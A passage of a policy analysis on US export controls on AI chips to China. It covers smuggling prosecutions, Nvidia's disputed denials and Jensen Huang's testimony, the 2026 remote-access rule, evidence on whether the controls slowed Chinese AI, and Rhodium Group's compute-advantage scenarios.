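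Prosecutors have better evidence about individual cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors charged two other men and alleged that members of the network replaced Nvidia's labels with a made-up company's. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips, or about 4% of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a single year.

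In a much larger case in March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the US server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its founders. They alleged that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia as part of a scheme to divert them to China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025. They also alleged that the group set up dummy servers to deceive auditors. If the allegations are true, inspectors need to check serial numbers or test the chips, because dummy servers can pass for real ones in a visual check.

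Both cases involve people and companies that US prosecutors could reach, and products whose US designer kept sales records. Neither involves the foreign-to-foreign sales that worried Kilcrease most. Prosecutors will bring fewer cases over those sales because the evidence is abroad, so the number of convictions is a poor measure of how common such sales are.

The cases also show that BIS is not the only check on exports. The Justice Department can prosecute even if BIS does not grow, and server makers can refuse suspicious orders. But neither can replace the early checks that Kilcrease wanted, because prosecutors usually act after the chips have gone, and server makers earn money from an order even if the buyer plans to divert the servers.

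### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has denied knowing that its customers diverted chips to China. After the Super Micro charges, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed the denial in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They urged him to halt sales of Nvidia processors and server systems to China and Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

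Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes how Congress returned to the subject in November 2026, after Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy became public. Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month. *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs* (Bangura, 2026) reports that the company then expanded its export control compliance programmes. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that federal investigators were also looking into whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

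Huang told House investigators on 1 December that he did not know about key aspects of the business and had no role in critical vetting procedures. Lawmakers accused him of "willful blindness", according to Schifrin's *'Willful blindness'* (2026). The phrase has legal weight because the export regulations treat awareness that a diversion is highly probable as knowledge of it. Investigators can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoided the facts. A chief executive's ignorance is therefore not always a defence, but prosecutors would still have to show that he avoided the facts on purpose. No court has found that Huang or Nvidia did so.

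Two days later, senators on the Banking Committee asked Huang how his company's chips might have reached China and in what numbers. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire, the former official who favours tighter equipment controls, discusses what remained unanswered. Almost three years earlier, Kilcrease had asked the same committee to have the government investigate illicit access to chips.

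Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that lawmakers also called for oversight of how the Commerce Department had handled export policy. Kilcrease joined the debate that month with *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*, an article written with her CNAS colleague Vivek Chilukuri. Congress already had plenty of export control proposals to consider, which Feith had described in June as a "historic package of bills."

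The 2026 licensing policy complicates the argument for stronger enforcement. By May, BIS had approved roughly 880,000 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, more than six times Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. If the buyers had received them all, even stopping all smuggling would have made a limited difference to the total.

### Remote access

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. A developer in Beijing can rent computing power from a data centre in Singapore, send its data there and get back a trained AI model. The chips never enter China, so a control on shipments to China doesn't apply. Kilcrease raised the problem in October 2023, but the US government took another three years to restrict the practice.

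The rule tightening controls on remote access to AI technology came into force on 19 November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre business, is one company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers. If it did, the rental itself may well have been legal at the time.

BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or Macau or have their ultimate parent there. The requirement also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule extends the country-wide approach of the October 7 controls to rented computing power.

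The requirement will be hard to police for much the same reasons as the foreign direct product rules. The data centre's owner and its customer may both be foreign companies. A Chinese developer could rent through an intermediary registered elsewhere, or spread its work over several data centres to stay below a "significant" amount at each. Customs officers would have no shipment to stop. BIS would need the operator's customer records and a way to establish who controls each customer, which makes the intelligence support Kilcrease requested more important.

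The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was unusually open about who wrote its remote-access rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. BIS may have lacked the capacity to write it, or the White House may not have trusted the Commerce Department with it. Kilcrease had complained that agencies handled economic security separately, so she might welcome the wider involvement, but BIS still has to administer the rule.

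The rule will add to the workload of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to Morrison Foerster, it restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain conditions and the exporter reports the transaction. Other buyers in those five countries, including those with no connection to China, now need BIS approval for advanced chips.

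## Have the controls slowed China's AI development?

The United States could be trying to keep restricted chips out of China to stop its progress in AI, to slow it, or to stay ahead of it. Each aim needs different evidence, though people often treat them as one. Any clear advance by a Chinese company shows that the controls have not stopped progress. To show that they have slowed it, an analyst has to estimate how fast China would have moved without them. A US lead is easier to observe, but it also depends on how fast US companies move, so it could grow without help from the controls or shrink even while the controls slow China.

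The Congressional Research Service describes the official aims as slowing China's development of competitive capabilities and sustaining the US lead. Wessner thinks the controls can slow China's development but can't sustain the US lead in the long run.

Kilcrease has described the US government as aiming to stop China's progress in at least some fields, which is a stronger goal than the one she sets out herself. Palmer (2023), in *‘An Act of War’*, a New York Times Magazine article, quoted her as saying that Washington had decided "there are key tech areas that China should not advance in", and she added that these areas would power future economic growth. In her recommendations to the Senate six months later, she wrote about using economic tools to maintain a US technological lead.

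How the controls should work depends on their aim. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* contrasts "freeze in place" controls with a "sliding scale". A freeze keeps the limit on chip performance fixed while US technology advances, so the best chip China can legally buy falls further behind every year. A sliding scale raises the limit over time to keep China a certain distance behind, which is enough if the aim is to maintain a US lead. Approving H200 sales was a step towards a sliding scale.

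Trying to deny China computing power altogether makes the scope of the controls harder to limit, because each new way of getting that power requires another rule. CNAS's *U.S. Chip Controls and the Future of AI Compute* (2024), which introduces an episode of Kilcrease's podcast, says this aim had led to an ever-expanding set of controls.

### Kilcrease's evidence

"We've removed choice," Kilcrease told Palmer in July 2023. She meant that before the controls, Chinese companies could choose between commercial interests and national self-reliance. An internet company, for example, could buy the best American chip even if Beijing wanted it to support a domestic supplier. Once the United States banned the sale, the company needed the domestic supplier to succeed.

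Kilcrease's main example was Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in 2023. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the phone's processor, and SMIC manufactured it using a 7-nanometre process. (The number names a manufacturing generation, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. Kilcrease told the Senate that Huawei had responded to US controls by investing more heavily in its own chip capacity, "with some degree of success". She gave this as a reason to doubt that the foreign direct product rules were having their intended effect.

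The phone is weaker evidence about the October 7 controls than it first appears. Huawei was responding mainly to a rule BIS wrote against it in 2020, two years before those controls. SMIC also depended on imported machines, so its success partly reflects how much equipment China had bought before the restrictions tightened. AI processors are also much larger than phone processors, which makes them more likely to contain manufacturing defects, so a factory that can supply a popular phone may still struggle to make AI chips in large numbers.

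Kilcrease told senators that the long-term effectiveness of the new kinds of controls was still unproven. She asked Congress to have evaluators assess how much the foreign direct product rules had spurred innovation in China.

Kilcrease's best-documented statements on this question predate DeepSeek's breakthrough and the dispute over H20 and H200 sales. Several of her colleagues took a position on the sales. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), a collection of the think tank's work on chips, includes an argument that selling AI chips to China outright reduces the US lead for little benefit, but this isn't evidence that Kilcrease agrees. In November 2026, according to CNAS, she told Bloomberg that the allegations of chip diversion and Chinese influence at Nvidia were serious and deserved a thorough investigation, but she was commenting on enforcement. A proposal she wrote with her colleague Geoffrey Gertz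 for an agreement among chip-producing allies again emphasizes a lead, since its stated purpose is to reinforce US and allied leadership.

### Chinese chips and computing power in 2026

The newest chip figures suggest that China's domestic industry is a long way from replacing Nvidia. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, said in June that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, took these figures from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. By then, Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months and still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022.

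The difference in quantity is larger. Feith cited 2026 estimates from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, which convert all production into equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a much newer chip than the H100. The estimates put US production at about 6.89 million and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, roughly 1–2% of the US figure.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a chip count, apparently for the same company and year. It reports that the company will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips, with less than 1% of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce. If each chip is between a fifth and an eighth as powerful as Nvidia's best, 750,000 of them would equal about 94,000–150,000 top Nvidia chips. That is within the Institute for Progress range, but it is about 1.4–2.2% of the institute's figure for US output, which is higher than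 the paper's figure of less than 1%.

But Huawei's production understates China's computing power, because Chinese companies also use chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. In its December 2026 scenarios, Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six or seven times as much computing power installed in 2027 as Chinese firms have available from all sources, unless Washington tightens its controls. The estimates for 2026 production alone suggest a US advantage of between 40 and 110 times.

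US policy can quickly change China's total AI computing power. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimated that the January 2026 rule would allow sales of about 890,000 H200-class chips, and concluded that exports on this scale would seriously boost China's most advanced AI. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 but more memory. If China had two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the full allowance would have added about 45%. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) also called these chips a significant step up from what China could get domestically. Deliveries fell far short of the allowance, so most of the added computing power had not reached China by late 2026.

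### DeepSeek and the gap between models

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for just $5.6 million. It then released R1, a cheap model designed for step-by-step reasoning. Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese AI, because engineers short of computing power were finding ways to use it more efficiently.

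RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that DeepSeek had exploited gaps in the controls, including smuggling and the sale of chips that matched US performance despite the October 2022 rules. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which BIS did not restrict until October 2023. Its model is therefore much better evidence of what a Chinese company could do with a strong American chip than without one. The $5.6 million cost figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips.

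Another explanation for DeepSeek's efficiency has little to do with export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek* traces some of DeepSeek's methods to High-Flyer, the Chinese trading firm it grew out of, which was already working hard to get more from its computers. A company that knows how to train models cheaply has good reason to do so even when chips are plentiful, so scarcity may have increased DeepSeek's efforts without having prompted them. CSIS did see some merit in parts of the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China's AI sector.

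Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones depend heavily on the models and the test used. DeepSeek's GPT-4-level model appeared 21 months after GPT-4, but R1 came only about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Neither interval measures the gap in December 2026. Such comparisons also usually cover released models, so they miss whatever a laboratory is using internally.

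A small gap would not show that the controls had failed. Chinese companies had time to stockpile chips before the rules took effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that they may have been helped by China's antitrust terms, which since 2020 have required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. Companies then bought the weaker chips designed for China, while some used smuggled chips or rented better ones abroad. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Fist, found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had been trained on Chinese chips.

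Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith said Chinese laboratories were doing this at scale without permission. The resulting model may score well partly because a US company has already paid for much of the computing.

Companies in a country with less computing power can also concentrate it on a few models, though they may then run fewer experiments or serve customers more slowly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a sixfold disadvantage equals about 15 months of growth. Chinese models could still be less than 15 months behind, because a company can devote more of its chips to one model or train it more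 efficiently.

A large US lead would not show that the controls had worked, because US companies were ahead before October 2022 and had more money to spend on computing. Nvidia's chips would have kept improving with or without the controls, so some of its growing lead over Huawei comes from its own progress.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would compare China's AI industry with what it would have become without the controls. Nobody can observe that, but some comparisons come closer than a ranking of models. Analysts could use the growth in Chinese companies' computing power before October 2022 to project how much they would have had later, then compare that with what they had from all sources, at home and abroad. They would need to allow for stockpiling, which makes the early effects look too small and may make later ones look sudden.

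AI companies in Europe could serve as a comparison group, since they can buy almost any chip they can afford. If they trail the US leaders by as much as Chinese companies do, then something other than chip access, such as money or talent, probably explains much of China's gap. The comparison would be imperfect because China has a larger home market and a government more willing to direct investment.

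The test would also have to assess each kind of control separately, because a single verdict could hide a success in one area and a failure in another. A ban on finished chips can hurt an AI company within months, but a ban on chipmaking equipment may not reduce China's chip production until existing machines wear out or a factory tries to move to a newer process.

### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

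Feith believes the controls have worked and are widening the US lead. His clearest example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, where US coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has helped keep China from making the most advanced chips at scale. That restriction is older than the October 7 controls, as is the Huawei rule behind Kilcrease's example, so the strongest arguments for and against the controls both rely largely on earlier measures.

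Feith's more direct evidence for the period since 2022 is that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as a major constraint. They have commercial reasons to ask for more chips, but they also know their own needs, and admitting to a shortage does not help their reputation. Their statements are good evidence that the controls hurt, but they do not show how much the controls have slowed China's AI development.

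Opponents argue that the controls help China in the long run. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) says the restrictions hasten China's rise by giving Chinese suppliers customers who would rather have bought American chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. Huang and Amodei both have a business interest in the outcome, since Nvidia wants the sales and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would use the chips.

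ITIF itself reports that when Washington reopened H20 sales in August 2025, China responded the following month by banning its companies from buying Nvidia products. This complicates ITIF's argument. If Beijing will protect Huawei's market even when American chips are available, lifting US controls won't necessarily restore China's dependence on those chips.

The United States gave Chinese companies back some of the choice that Kilcrease said it had removed, but Beijing then restricted it. Still, she was probably right that the original controls had a lasting effect on how Chinese buyers think. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in China over whether buying H200s would recreate a dependence that the country had just escaped. Companies that had built their systems around the H20 were suddenly exposed when Washington halted sales in April 2025.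 After that, even a company that cares only about profit has reason to keep a Chinese supplier.

Feith, like the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, replies that Beijing's campaign began before the chip rules. He points to solar panels, drones and other industries that China came to dominate without facing comparable US controls, and thinks that selling it more chips now would subsidise its efforts. The examples convincingly show that Beijing needs no provocation, but they don't show that the controls have added nothing. They also give little reason for confidence that China will fail in chips, since it succeeded in those industries.

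### Rhodium Group's scenarios

In December 2026, Rhodium Group estimated the US advantage over China in computing power under two possible US policies. In the first, President Trump takes a transactional approach and channels Chinese companies' remote access to American chips through large US cloud providers. The US advantage peaks at seven times in 2027, then falls by 2030 to five times if China struggles to expand its chip production, or three times if it succeeds. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. This doubles the 2027 advantage from six to 12 times. By 2030, the advantage is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly.

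| US policy | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead whether Chinese chip production is weak or strong. But Huang and ITIF would object that the policy affects production. If selling chips to China kept its industry weak and strict controls made it strong, the right comparison would be between chip sales with weak Chinese production (the second column of results) and strict enforcement with strong production (the third). The US advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. If Feith is right that Beijing will pursue self-reliance regardless of US policy, strict enforcement has a clear benefit, and a very large one if Chinese production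 is weak.

Even in the case least favourable to the controls, strict enforcement gives the United States a much larger advantage in 2027. Rhodium Group says the value of that temporary lead depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Some supporters of tighter controls expect models to develop their successors without human help within months, and believe the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive lead. Huang and others expect a more gradual process, in which China's ability to make its own chips by 2030 would matter more.

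Rhodium Group thinks Washington may well follow neither policy consistently, because it fears Chinese retaliation and because the people who influence White House technology policy keep changing. Beijing would meanwhile continue to pursue self-reliance.
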